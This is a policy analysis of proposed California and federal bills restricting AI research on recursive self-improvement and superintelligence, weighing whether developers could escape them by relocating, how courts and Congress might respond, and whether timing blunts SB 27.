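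A developer could try to avoid a hard limit on its main research program by moving its headquarters and researchers. That would be expensive, since most of the people it wants to hire live near San Francisco, but the company might move anyway. OpenAI had warned of departures over SB 1047, and a limit on research is a much stronger reason to leave than a duty to publish documents.

A developer might not escape California's research limits by moving to another state. In 2023 the Supreme Court let stand a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever the pigs were raised. California could similarly forbid sales in the state by any developer that breaks its research limits, wherever the research takes place. A company would then have to obey the limits or give up its Californian customers. The analogy is imperfect because the pork law covers how the product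 itself was made, whereas a chatbot sold in California may have nothing to do with the restricted research. A developer that moved away and sold nothing in California would be beyond the state's reach.

The reporting duties look safer in court than the research limits, since xAI has so far failed to block California's law on disclosing training data. The research limits would face a stronger argument that one state was controlling a national industry, and they would be an obvious target for the Justice Department's task force. Congress could also settle the dispute by passing the June draft, whose preemption clause would cover all three bills if they became law.

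### Which bills would bind and which would mainly signal

On 23 September 2026, before California's new session began, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. A November article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, reported that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and that Casar wanted the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

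The federal ban is symbolic for now, since it has no realistic chance of passing a divided Senate. SB 11 also looks symbolic. Even if it fails, it may make SB 27 seem moderate, and legislators who think a moratorium goes too far can vote for a limit instead.

AB 1 and SB 27 would bind companies if they passed in roughly their present form. They have a better chance than SB 1047 did, because both Newsom and his successor, Xavier Becerra, have expressed support for new rules. A vote for SB 27 would also reveal more about California's legislature than the fracking ban did about Vermont's, because California would be risking jobs and tax revenue it already has.

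Timing may weaken SB 27 more than any lawsuit would. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, and a bill that takes effect immediately needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Mowshowitz thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. If that is right, a limit that started in 2028 would come too late to slow it.
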